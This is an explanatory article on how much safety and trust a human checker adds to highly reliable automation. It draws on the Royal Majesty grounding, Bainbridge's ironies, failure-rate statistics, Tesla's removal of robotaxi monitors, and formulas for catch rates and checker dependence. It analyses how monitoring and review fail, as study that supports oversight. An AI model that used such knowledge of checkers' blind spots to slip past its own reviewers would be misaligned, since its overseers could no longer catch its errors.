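# Human checking of highly reliable automated systems: how much safety and trust it adds

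## What it means for a person to check a reliable machine

Human checking of an automated system means giving a person the job of noticing a machine's errors and correcting them before they do harm. Pilots watch autopilots, loan officers review computed credit scores, and drivers sit ready to take over from cars that steer themselves. Organisations usually add the person to make the work safer, to make other people willing to trust it, or both. Both benefits become harder to judge as the machine improves. If it fails only once in several years, the checker has almost nothing to correct and little practice, and there is little evidence of whether they could catch an error. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, examine this problem, and accident investigators have encountered it many times.

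### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the passenger ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers thought the ship was about 17 miles from there, in the shipping lane. Nobody was hurt, and damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to a loose cable.

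About 52 minutes after the ship left port, the cable to its GPS antenna separated at the connection. The receiver could no longer get the ship's position from satellites, so it switched to dead reckoning, estimating the position from the last known one and the ship's speed and compass heading. The estimate did not account for wind or sea. The wind blew from the east-northeast, and over the next day and a half the ship drifted slowly west while the display showed it on its planned track.

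The receiver did give a warning. It chirped for one second, and from then on its screen showed "SOL" and "DR" in small type. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the main console, and the installer had never connected its external alarm. It also flagged its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed the autopilot to read that flag. Another alarm should have sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. Earlier GPS dropouts had usually set it off, and the officers had come to rely on it. However, the autopilot also estimated position by dead reckoning, using the same speed and compass inputs, so once the receiver had switched modes, the alarm was comparing two results of the same calculation.

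Every hour the officers plotted the ship's position by hand on a paper chart, as the master required. But they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plots matched the electronic map without verifying it. The ship also carried Loran-C, a positioning system that uses radio stations on land, and it gave the correct position at the site of the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with the ship being many miles off its track by then. The second officer treated Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking.

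There was evidence outside the windows too. The chief officer saw a radar target roughly where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He couldn't see it through the glare on the water, but he took it for that buoy. It was probably a different one, which marked a wreck. The second officer, who relieved him, never saw the next buoy but told the master he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing. The depth alarm might have warned him as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it at zero, the setting for harbours.

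The error went undetected for more than 34 hours. The NTSB's finding of probable cause listed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system, inadequate training, deficiencies in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on what he saw and heard. It also suggested that three and a half years of good service from the GPS may have persuaded the officers that they no longer needed two independent sources of position. What they believed is partly guesswork, but it is clearer that three watch officers and a master were all checking the ship's position, and that most of their checks relied on the GPS, the instrument that had failed.

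### Watching, reviewing and standing by

People use the phrase "human checking" for at least three different jobs, and the crew of the Royal Majesty did some of each.

The watch officer's main job was continuous watching, in which a machine runs a process and a person follows along and must notice, without any prompt, when something has gone wrong. The time available depends on the process, from a day and a half for a drifting ship to perhaps a second or two for a car drifting out of its lane. The person can in principle see everything, including the instruments and the world outside, but nearly all of it looks normal nearly all the time. Cars at Level 2 on the scale of the engineering body SAE, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), depend on this kind of checking. PAVE's *SAE Levels* (2026), a handout for the public, states that the person "must constantly supervise"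 and counts as driving even with feet off the pedals.

A person who reviews decisions one at a time approves or rejects each of the machine's results, such as a credit score, before it takes effect. The decision waits for the reviewer, who may have minutes or hours, and the pressure comes from the length of the queue. The reviewer has less evidence than a watcher, usually just a file, and often the same file the machine used, with the machine's answer attached. A reviewer who sees only that file cannot discover that the file is wrong. The master of the Royal Majesty was in this position when he visited the bridge, looked at the plotted fixes and the map display, asked about the buoys and left satisfied.

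A person on standby may do other things until the system asks them to take over. This is SAE Level 3, where the person must drive "when the feature requests". For example, the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* says that automated lane keeping performs the driving task in place of the driver on motorway-type roads. The person has only the time between the request and the moment the car needs a driver, and must rely on what they can take in during that time, with no memory of the minutes before. *Level 3 Automated Driving*, a car industry association's explainer, warns that the driver may sometimes have to take over without a request, for instance after a mechanical failure, so a person on standby still has to do a little of the watcher's job.

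On the Royal Majesty, the people monitoring the system missed the error for 34 hours. The takeover began at about 22:20, when the ship veered unexpectedly and the second officer switched to manual steering. The master ran to the bridge, turned on a second radar, saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away and ordered hard right rudder. The ship grounded at 22:25, about five minutes after the takeover began and before the helmsman could respond.

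### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

Twelve years earlier, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained why jobs like these go badly. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. It begins with a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and tries to remove him. The designer automates everything he can think how to automate, which leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks with little planned support. The main ones are monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

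Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. After years of watching, a once-skilled operator may overcorrect like a beginner and then be unable to tell whether the readings show a fault in the plant or the effects of his own mistakes. He takes over when something unusual is wrong, so he needs more skill than average when he is likely to have less. His knowledge of the plant fades too, since people learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the experience of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have it.

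An operator summoned by an alarm also lacks a sense of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm has no time to do this and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge thought that a person who only watches, and calls for help if needed, still faces these difficulties. People cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens, so designers add an alarm, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, because a person can copy out readings without taking them in. This closely matches what happened on the Royal Majesty, where the officers plotted hourly positions using coordinates from a screen that also showed the letters SOL and DR, and all of them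 testified to not seeing the letters. Good automation can even hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, so Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

Bainbridge's most serious objection concerns the operator's competence. The organisation installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, but asks the operator to confirm that it is doing the job well. She called this "an impossible task". If the computer uses more factors than a person can, and works faster, the operator cannot retrace its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

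That seems too strong as a general rule. It holds where the only way to check the machine is to do its work again. The Royal Majesty's officers could have compared two sets of coordinates, which takes far less skill than computing either, or looked to see whether a buoy was there. A checker with evidence from outside the machine can sometimes catch errors in work he could never do himself. Bainbridge's paper gives good reasons to expect that people will miss rare failures, but it does not estimate how many.

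She wanted to keep human operators, but recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. People can help with slower failures if they have had practice. So the last of her ironies is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on operator training. She also noted that the public may refuse to accept a high-risk system with no human component, even if engineers think a human adds little.

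### Terms for judging a check

The *machine error rate* is the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong in a way that could cause harm. The *catch rate* is the share of those errors that the human checker notices and corrects in time. By this definition, the lookouts caught no errors, because no correction followed their reports. A checker can also do damage by overruling a correct machine decision, which is a *wrong override*.

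*Independence* means that the checker is no more likely to miss an error because the machine has made it. The second officer's check was not independent. He had sighted the buoys on earlier trips and knew they should be there, but the faulty position gave him a reason to explain the missing one away. A *silent failure* is a machine error that comes with no alarm or other sign. The NTSB used the word "silent" for the Royal Majesty's navigation failure. There was no sign of it where the officers sat, although there had been a chirp and two small codes in another room.

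Attention can lapse in several ways. The *vigilance decrement* is a person's declining ability to detect rare events as they keep watching for them, and it can occur without automation. *Automation complacency* means checking an automated process less than its risk calls for, so that the person misses its failures or notices them late; leaving the Loran-C unread is an example. *Automation bias* means accepting a machine's advice, or its silence, instead of examining the evidence oneself, as when an officer hears of strange lights and relies on the map. An organisation can test checkers or keep them alert by inserting a known error, called a *planted error*, into their work.

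Trust is harder to define and measure. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, since an operator may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted only if the machine's trustworthiness caused it. They propose testing this by changing how good the machine is and seeing whether trust changes too. Trust based on an attractive interface would not change, so it is unwarranted even if the machine is excellent. Researchers' measures do not yet reflect these distinctions. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers have used the number of times people follow a machine's predictions to measure both well-placed trust and appropriate reliance. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) cites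 recent work in explainable AI which found that what people say about their trust can differ from what they do.

Few organisations can degrade a working safety system to see who notices, so a slightly looser standard is more practical for someone deciding about a check. *Warranted trust* is reliance supported by the evidence about the system and its checks. *Felt trust* is the confidence people report or show, whether or not the evidence supports it. The master's felt trust was high when he left the bridge at about 22:10, 15 minutes before the grounding.

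### The choice of arrangement

The simplest option is to let the machine work alone and accept its error rate. Adding a human checker is better if the errors the person catches outweigh the wrong overrides and justify the cost. That depends a good deal on whether the person watches, reviews or stands by, and on whether they have evidence that is unavailable to the machine.

Some arrangements automate the supervision as well. The maker of the Royal Majesty's autopilot had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a faultless system, and proposed automating the supervision as the next stage of development. After the ship ran aground, the NTSB similarly said that the accident might not have happened if the autopilot had compared the GPS with an independent receiver and sounded an alarm when they disagreed. A person would still have had to answer the alarm, but would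 have had hours to respond and a specific discrepancy to investigate. The comparison could also fail, which raises Bainbridge's question of who would notice a broken alarm.

Choosing between these arrangements requires an estimate of how often the machine fails, including failures that nobody notices. The Royal Majesty's officers had years of experience with their GPS, but they knew only about its obvious failures.

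## Find out how often the machine fails, and how sure that figure is

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to run the machine, count its failures and divide by the amount of work it did. The unit of work might be a loan decision, a mile of road or an hour of flight. For protection systems, such as those that shut down a nuclear reactor, engineers count the occasions when the system has to act, which they call demands. This method soon gives a good figure for a machine that fails often, but when there are few or no failures to count, the estimate depends mostly on how long people have been watching the machine.

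### The rule of three

A machine that has made n decisions without a failure may still fail. Suppose each decision fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance equals 0.05 when p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, the machine would have had less than a 5% chance of that record. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the rate, and call this the rule of three. For example, an error rate of 1% is still plausible after 300 loan decisions without an error.

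Robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, are a current example. Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, reported figures from Tesla's July earnings call. If they are accurate, the upper bound on the rate of notable incidents is 3/380,000, or about one per 127,000 miles. The true rate could be far lower, but we can't tell from the mileage alone.

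Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if the only evidence about a system is a period of running without failure, it has roughly an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. By that estimate, after Tesla's 380,000 miles without a failure, the chance of another 380,000 without one was about 50%.

### Rates too low to test

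For the most critical machines, testing would take impossibly long. Rushby's *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* gives the example of flight control, where the target may be less than one failure per billion hours. He estimates that random testing can establish failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000 demands, but that the flight control target would need 114,000 years of testing, which is a billion hours. By the rule of three, 95% confidence that the system meets the target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need more than 300 years.

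*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reaches the same conclusion, and argues that building several versions of the software doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can test whether the versions fail independently. *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2010) explains why versions usually don't fail independently. Some demands are harder than others, so when one version fails, the demand is probably a hard one and the other version is more likely to fail too. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, the pair will generally fail together more often than once in a million. The correct figure is the product of the two rates plus a covariance, which is positive when the same demands are hard for both versions, so a buyer should be wary if a supplier has only multiplied the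 two rates.

Engineers can justify a lower failure rate than testing alone supports if they also examine how the software was built. Rushby's method starts from the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it runs. The overall failure rate is at most the chance that the software is imperfect multiplied by its failure rate if it is. Suppose testing supports a rate of 1 failure in 1,000 demands, and the assessors think there is a 10% chance that the software is imperfect. They can then claim 1 in 10,000, with about a tenth of the testing needed to show that rate directly. But the 10% is a judgement, and Rushby acknowledges that such judgements are hard to verify. He observes that no airliner has crashed because of its software, and says he does not know how much of that record is due to the certification process and how much to the testing.

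The method works best for simple software. Littlewood and Rushby describe the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England, whose main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code. Assessors did not think anyone could plausibly call that system perfect, so they required it to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler, so a claim that it was perfect was at least conceivable. With such a backup, multiplying the main system's failure rate by the chance that the backup is imperfect gives a safe upper bound on the chance that both fail. Rushby then adds an allowance for mistakes common to both, such as a misunderstood requirement. In his example the product is one in a million and the allowance is one in 100,000, so shared mistakes account for about 90% of the remaining risk.

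### How many miles are enough

Driving software is far too complicated for anyone to claim it is perfect, so most of the evidence has to come from the road. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how many miles this would take. The American death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three again, a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires a count of nearly a hundred deaths.

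Tesla's 380,000 miles were about 0.14% of the smallest of those distances. Waymo, a leading competitor, has come much closer, claiming more than 200 million driverless miles with passengers, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. Injury crashes are far more common than deaths, so a record of that size can measure them much better. But even with no deaths, 200 million miles would only put an upper limit of 1.5 per 100 million miles on the death rate, and that limit is still above the human rate.

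### How Tesla withdrew its monitors

Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025 with an employee in the front seat who had access to some of the controls. On 22 January 2026 it began offering rides without one in "a few" of its vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). The next day, Hurd's *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars* (2026) reported that the monitors were following in other cars. The unsupervised fleet stayed small for a while. At one point it had peaked at eight cars, and observers had not seen at least four of them for a month, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut*.

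By August the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without monitors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). Tesla announced that its Robotaxis had driven 1 million unsupervised miles as of 3 September, though staff could still occasionally drive a car by remote control (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). In the San Francisco Bay Area, California's rules still required a monitor in every car, according to James.

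Companies must report robotaxi crashes to the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 24 driverless crashes in those reports over nearly 2 million miles through September, or about one per 80,000 miles. With a count of only 24, chance alone gives that rate a 95% range of about one crash per 56,000 miles to one per 130,000.

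Three of the crashes happened in May and three in June, so at least six had happened when Tesla announced "zero notable incidents". Both statements could be true, because some of the reported events were very small. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, lists a pothole at 5 mph, a car that someone else rear-ended and contact with an SUV at 0.40 mph. But Motorhead's count also includes a crash that put someone in hospital, so Tesla's zero means little until the company says what it counts as notable.

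Crashes rose from three a month to nine in August and six in September, which Motorhead treats as a deterioration, but the fleet was also growing very quickly. The driverless cars crashed roughly once per 45,000 miles up to the end of July and once per 100,000 miles after that, so they seem to have improved, if anything. With so few crashes, even that improvement could be luck.

Tesla's earlier record doesn't show how safe its cars are without a monitor. Motorhead counts 19 crashes with monitors in the front seat, but these are failures of the car and monitor together. If a monitor brakes in time, the car's error doesn't appear in the crash count. Estimating the machine's error rate from supervised driving therefore also requires counting the monitors' corrections and judging which ones prevented harm. James notes that Tesla has not published detailed data on safety or on disengagements,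 when the automation hands over control or a person takes it. An organisation that plans to remove its checkers should collect this data while it still has them.

Remote operators complicate the count further. Motorhead found that a remote operator was driving in five crashes, three of them after January. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not go on by itself. The car had failed safely and then a person crashed it, which arguably counts as one failure by the car and one by the operator. Loynds remarks that every takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, as expected, since takeovers without a collision don't produce crash reports.

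### What an average rate hides

Even a precise average error rate applies only to the mix of conditions in which it was measured. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error at one in a million ordinary junctions, but at one in 1,000 junctions where a police officer is directing traffic. If 1% of its junctions have an officer, it makes an error about once in 91,000 junctions, and most of those errors happen at the junctions with an officer, which the average doesn't show. If the company expands into a city centre where the share is 10%, the rate rises to about one in 9,900, even though the car hasn't changed.

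The rule of three also assumes that failures are independent, which software failures often aren't. As Rushby points out, a bug that causes a failure will do so every time similar circumstances arise. The randomness is in when those circumstances arise. A thousand cars with the same software share the same bugs, so an unfamiliar situation that affects a whole city can make many of them fail on the same day. A million miles on the same few streets is also weaker evidence than a million miles on varied ones.

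Changes to the machine also weaken the evidence. Strictly, the count of failure-free work restarts from zero with each new version. That is too harsh for a small, well-tested change, but a fix can introduce a new fault, so someone has to justify counting the old version's miles. Tesla's Cybercab, which entered service in Austin on 3 September, has no permanent steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the data behind the car's safety certification (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Most of the million miles Tesla announced that day must have come from its earlier robotaxi, the Model Y.

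Finally, the count leaves out silent failures. In October 2026 NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner sent three links to videos, and NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes. If the allegation is true, the cars were making an error that could kill a child, and no crash total would have included it. The Royal Majesty's GPS also had an excellent record, partly because nobody was checking it against another source.

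The remedy is to audit a random sample of the machine's decisions against evidence that the machine did not supply. The rule of three applies to audits as well, so if auditors check 3,000 decisions and find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 1 in 1,000. This assumes that the auditors would recognise any error they saw. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 1 in 500.

### When doubt is a reason for a checker

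Anyone deciding whether to add a human check should look at the upper bound on the machine's failure rate as well as the best estimate. If the machine would be acceptable even at the upper bound, uncertainty about the rate is no reason to add a person. For example, a sorting machine that has handled 30,000 parcels without an error probably misdirects no more than one in 10,000, which a depot can tolerate.

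The case for a checker is stronger when the best estimate of the failure rate is acceptable but the upper bound is not. This is common when a machine is new, has had a major update or has moved into unfamiliar conditions. The checker may prevent some of the harm while evidence accumulates, and each correction, if someone records it, reveals a failure without the harm it would usually cause. This works only if the checker can notice the failures and has time to act. The arrangement should also be temporary. The organisation should decide beforehand how much failure-free work would justify removing the checker, and what kind of change would bring them back. Tesla's decision to move its checkers from the front seat to a following car was reasonable in outline, but the company did not publish the data outsiders would need to judge the timing.

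Doubt about a machine's reliability is a poor reason to add a human checker when failures are too rare for anyone to learn from. Someone who watches a machine for 1,000 hours a year over 40 years sees 40,000 hours of its work. If it fails once in a billion hours, only about one such career in 25,000 will include a failure. Nobody could learn from operation whether the machine is that reliable, or how many of its failures the checker would catch. Adding a checker therefore leaves two unmeasured rates instead of one. More verification, or a simple automatic monitor that engineers can examine thoroughly, is likely to increase confidence more.

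Adding a checker is also the wrong way to address doubts about silent failures if the checker will see only what the machine sees. A bank worried about false incomes in its loan files would learn more by phoning the employers of a few hundred randomly chosen applicants.

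## Work out what a human check would add

A human checker removes some of the machine's errors and introduces new ones. Rough figures for both are enough to estimate whether the check would reduce harm. Even if the figures are guesses, the estimate shows how good a checker would have to be to help at all.

### The harm formula

Suppose a person reviews every decision that a machine makes. The machine error rate is p and the person's catch rate is d, so errors get past both of them at a rate of p(1 − d). The machine is right in the remaining 1 − p of its decisions, but the person overrules it in a share f of those. A wrong override may do more or less damage than a machine error, so its rate has to be multiplied by h, the average harm of a wrong override relative to that of a machine error. The total rate of harm, counted in machine errors, is:

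p(1 − d) + (1 − p)fh

Without the checker it would be p, so the check helps only if:

pd > (1 − p)fh

The left side is the harm the checker prevents, and the right side is the harm the checker causes.

People who plan a check often leave out the right side of the formula, the harm a check can do. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), which works out which of a classifier's results to send for review, explicitly assumes that reviewers are always correct (d = 1 and f = 0). That is a fair simplification for studying how to divide up the work, but it can't help anyone decide whether to have reviewers, because it rules out any harm from a check. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight that grew out of a multidisciplinary research seminar, includes the risks that human intervention introduces among those that oversight should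 reduce.

The value of h depends on what an override does. If an officer on the Royal Majesty had wrongly distrusted the GPS, the ship might have lost a few minutes while he compared it with the Loran-C, so h would have been close to zero. A driver who wrongly grabs the wheel at motorway speed could cause a crash as bad as the one they feared, so h could be 1 or more. Designers can sometimes lower h by letting the checker pause a decision and ask for more evidence instead of reversing it immediately.

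### An illustrative example

In this hypothetical example, a machine makes a million decisions and gets 1 in 10,000 wrong. A checker reviews every decision and wrongly overrules 1 in 10,000 of the correct ones. Each wrong override does half as much harm as a machine error (h = 0.5).

The machine alone makes 100 errors, each counted as one harm. A checker who catches 90% of them misses 10 and makes about 100 wrong overrides, which count as 50 harms, so the total is about 60. A checker who catches 33% misses 67 and makes just as many wrong overrides, so the total is about 117, which is worse than having no checker. The break-even catch rate is about 50%.

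Now suppose engineers make the machine ten times better, so that it causes only 10 harms by itself. If the rate of wrong overrides stays the same, even a checker who catches all 10 errors will cause 50 other harms. To break even, this checker would have to cut wrong overrides from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000. Checkers may well overrule a better machine less often, but they may also catch fewer of its errors. An organisation should repeat the calculation whenever the machine improves, because a check that was worth having may have become harmful.

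Dividing both sides of the break-even condition by the rate of wrong overrides shows that the check helps if the number of machine errors corrected, divided by the number of wrong overrides, is greater than h. The checker with a catch rate of 0.9 corrects 90 errors and overrules 100 correct decisions, which gives a ratio of 0.9. This is above the h of 0.5, so the check helps even though most of the overrides are mistakes. An organisation can count both kinds of override from its own records, provided that someone later establishes which ones were right. It does not need to know the machine error rate or the catch rate to do this, but without them it cannot tell how many errors still get through.

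The formula also leaves out the cost of the checker's time. In the example, the better checker prevents a net 40 harms in a million reviews, or one in every 25,000. At a minute per review, that is about 420 hours of work for each harm prevented, which is reasonable if the harm is a death but far too much if it is a misdirected parcel. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) includes this cost in an experiment in which an AI model reviewed drafted briefs. With the costs that the researchers wrote into the reviewer's instructions, review was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of the drafts were defective. Other costs would give a different threshold, but for routine work with a very reliable machine, the cost of review may be enough to rule it out, even without counting wrong overrides.

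### What makes up a catch rate

To correct an error, a checker has to look at the relevant evidence, notice that something is wrong, judge that the machine is mistaken and act in time. The catch rate is the product of the chances of success at each step, given success at the earlier steps. If each of the four steps succeeds 90% of the time, the catch rate is 66%. At 76% each, it is 33%, the same as the harmful checker's rate in the example. A catch rate of 90% requires more than 97% at every step. On the Royal Majesty all four steps failed, from the crew not using the Loran-C to the master turning too late.

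*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) shows how the success rates of successive steps multiply. It simulates reviews of payments in SNAP, the American food benefit programme. The roles are partly reversed, since an AI system looks for errors and a person corrects them, but the arithmetic is the same. The AI flags 80% of the errors it could in principle detect, and the reviewer corrects 80% of the real errors among the flags, so 64% of detectable errors are corrected. When the researchers lowered either rate to 60%, that share fell to 48%. In both cases, reviewing only the AI's flags brought 17 jurisdictions to the target, compared with 21 when human correction was perfect. Even perfect flagging did nothing about types of error that the AI could not detect. Similarly, a human checker cannot catch an error that leaves no trace in the evidence they have.

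The first step, looking, depends on what the checker believes about the machine. In *Counting the Bandages*, the researchers told an AI reviewer that 3% of drafts were defective when the true figure was 30%. It looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. When they told it the true rate, it looked something up in every review and no wrong figures reached the client. The misinformed reviewer checked less but was no more lenient about what it did check. This reviewer was a model following the cost arithmetic in its instructions, so the experiment is weak evidence about human psychology. It does suggest that checking less can be a sensible response to a machine's good reputation, and that a smaller share of errors will then be caught if the machine is less reliable than its reputation.

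Splitting the catch rate into steps also helps to find what is wrong with a check. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes measurable signs for several conditions of effective review. For example, an organisation can compare the time reviewers take with the time available, or have them record a judgement before they see the machine's and count how often the two differ. The paper also argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not really reviewing. This is a good test when errors are common, but it takes a long time when they are rare. The better checker in the example makes only about 190 overrides in a million decisions, including both right and wrong ones. By the rule of three, a run without overrides would become suspicious only after about 16,000 decisions.

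### How much of the work to review

Organisations often review only part of a machine's work. If they choose the cases at random and review a share r, the checker removes a share rd of the errors. Leaving wrong overrides aside, errors remain at a rate of p(1 − rd). Setting that equal to a target rate t gives the share to review:

r = (1 − t/p)/d

Suppose the target in the example is 3 harms per 100,000 decisions, or 30 per million. The checker then has to remove 70% of the errors. With a catch rate of 0.9, that means reviewing 78% of the decisions. With a catch rate of 0.33, the formula gives 212%, so the checker can't meet the target. Even reviewing every decision would leave 67 errors per million.

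Wrong overrides make the target harder to meet. Reviewing 78% of the decisions leaves 30 machine errors but adds about 39 harms from wrong overrides, for a total of 69. Each further review at random brings the same average benefit, so this checker reaches its lowest total, 60 harms, by reviewing everything. The better checker can't meet the target of 30 either.

Reviewing only the cases in which the machine is most likely to be wrong is much more efficient. Suppose 78% of the errors fall in the 10% of decisions where the machine is least confident. A checker with a catch rate of 0.9 who reviews only those decisions removes 70 errors and makes only about 10 wrong overrides. The total is 35 harms, compared with 60 when the same checker reviews everything. This assumes that the checker performs as well on doubtful cases as on ordinary ones, which may be optimistic. The other 22 errors are in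 the more confident decisions, which the checker never sees, so the organisation also needs a random audit to find out whether that number is growing.

How well this works depends on how well the machine's confidence predicts its errors. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audit cases, with questions such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence level, and a rule then determined which verdicts to accept and which to pass to a clinician. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify for a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, presumably because Sonnet 5's confidence predicted its errors better.

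Both shares are surprisingly large, since a perfect clinician reviewing only 12% or 13% of cases at random would bring either system to 76% on average. Part of the difference probably arises because Chatrath and colleagues require statistical support for the target on cases that weren't used to choose the rule, so a system has to beat the target by some margin to qualify. Anyone who must demonstrate a reliability level to a regulator will probably have to review more cases than the formula suggests.

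### When the checker tends to miss the same errors

The catch rate in the formula refers to the errors the machine actually makes, but organisations more often know how well a person does the task in general. If people miss 10% of problems when they work alone, a checker will miss 10% of the machine's errors only if the check is independent.

*Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) presented the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which estimates how often people fail at a series of tasks and accounts for dependence between their failures. In one example, one person does a job and another checks it. If each fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail only 1% of the time. Swain and Guttmann considered such independence very unusual.

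THERP has five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. Let k be the chance that someone fails at a task when nothing connects it to the task before. If the previous task has failed, the chance becomes:

- (1 + 19k)/20 at low dependence
- (1 + 6k)/7 at moderate dependence
- (1 + k)/2 at high dependence

The chance of failure is k at zero dependence and 1 at complete dependence. The three equations raise it 5%, 14% and 50% of the way from k to 1. The table applies them to the better checker in the example, who misses 10% of errors when independent.

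| Dependence | Errors missed | Catch rate | Harms per million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 90% | 60 |
| Low | 14.5% | 85.5% | 64 |
| Moderate | 23% | 77% | 73 |
| High | 55% | 45% | 105 |
| Complete | 100% | 0% | 150 |

At high dependence, a checker who would have prevented 40% of the harm makes things slightly worse than having no checker. More care would not help much, because a checker who misses only 1 error in 1,000 when working independently would still miss about 5% of errors at low dependence and 50% at high dependence. Money is therefore usually better spent on making the check more independent than on making an already careful checker more careful.

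Swain and Guttmann illustrate the levels of dependence with a tax return. Someone who checks a column of figures by adding it again from the top is likely to repeat any mistake, so dependence is high. Adding from the bottom lowers it, though a badly written 3 may still look like an 8. By the next day the person will have forgotten the sums, so a fresh calculation is practically independent. But if they misread an ambiguous instruction the first time, they will probably misread it again. An accountant who works from the client's own list of expenses depends completely on that list and cannot discover that it is false. Because the same check can be independent for one type of error and worthless for another, it makes sense to estimate the catch rate separately for each type that matters.

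These equations describe one human task following another, so using them for a person who checks a machine is an extrapolation. Their weights were also chosen by judgement. Swain and Guttmann first placed the intermediate levels at about 25%, 50% and 75%, but thought the jump from zero to low dependence was too large, so they chose new values. They called these interim and said that analysts should use measured rates wherever they had them. Yang and Park (2026) say in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the weights had no documented technical basis, but that analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

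Yang and Park made preliminary estimates of dependence from students operating a simplified nuclear plant simulator. Across eight pairs of tasks, the estimates ranged from about 20% to 100%, so even the lowest was above THERP's moderate level. However, each estimate comes from only 12 to 16 trials, and both tasks failed together in just one or two of them. Because every pair had at least one such double failure, the data favour high estimates. THERP's equations can therefore show how much dependence could matter, but not how dependent a particular check is.

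Under later guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, analysts work out how one failure changes the circumstances of the next task and adjust the estimate to match. This is useful for machine errors too. A machine that fails may leave the checker with a blank screen, which makes the error obvious, or with a plausible wrong answer, which makes the error harder to see.

### When the same cases are hard for both

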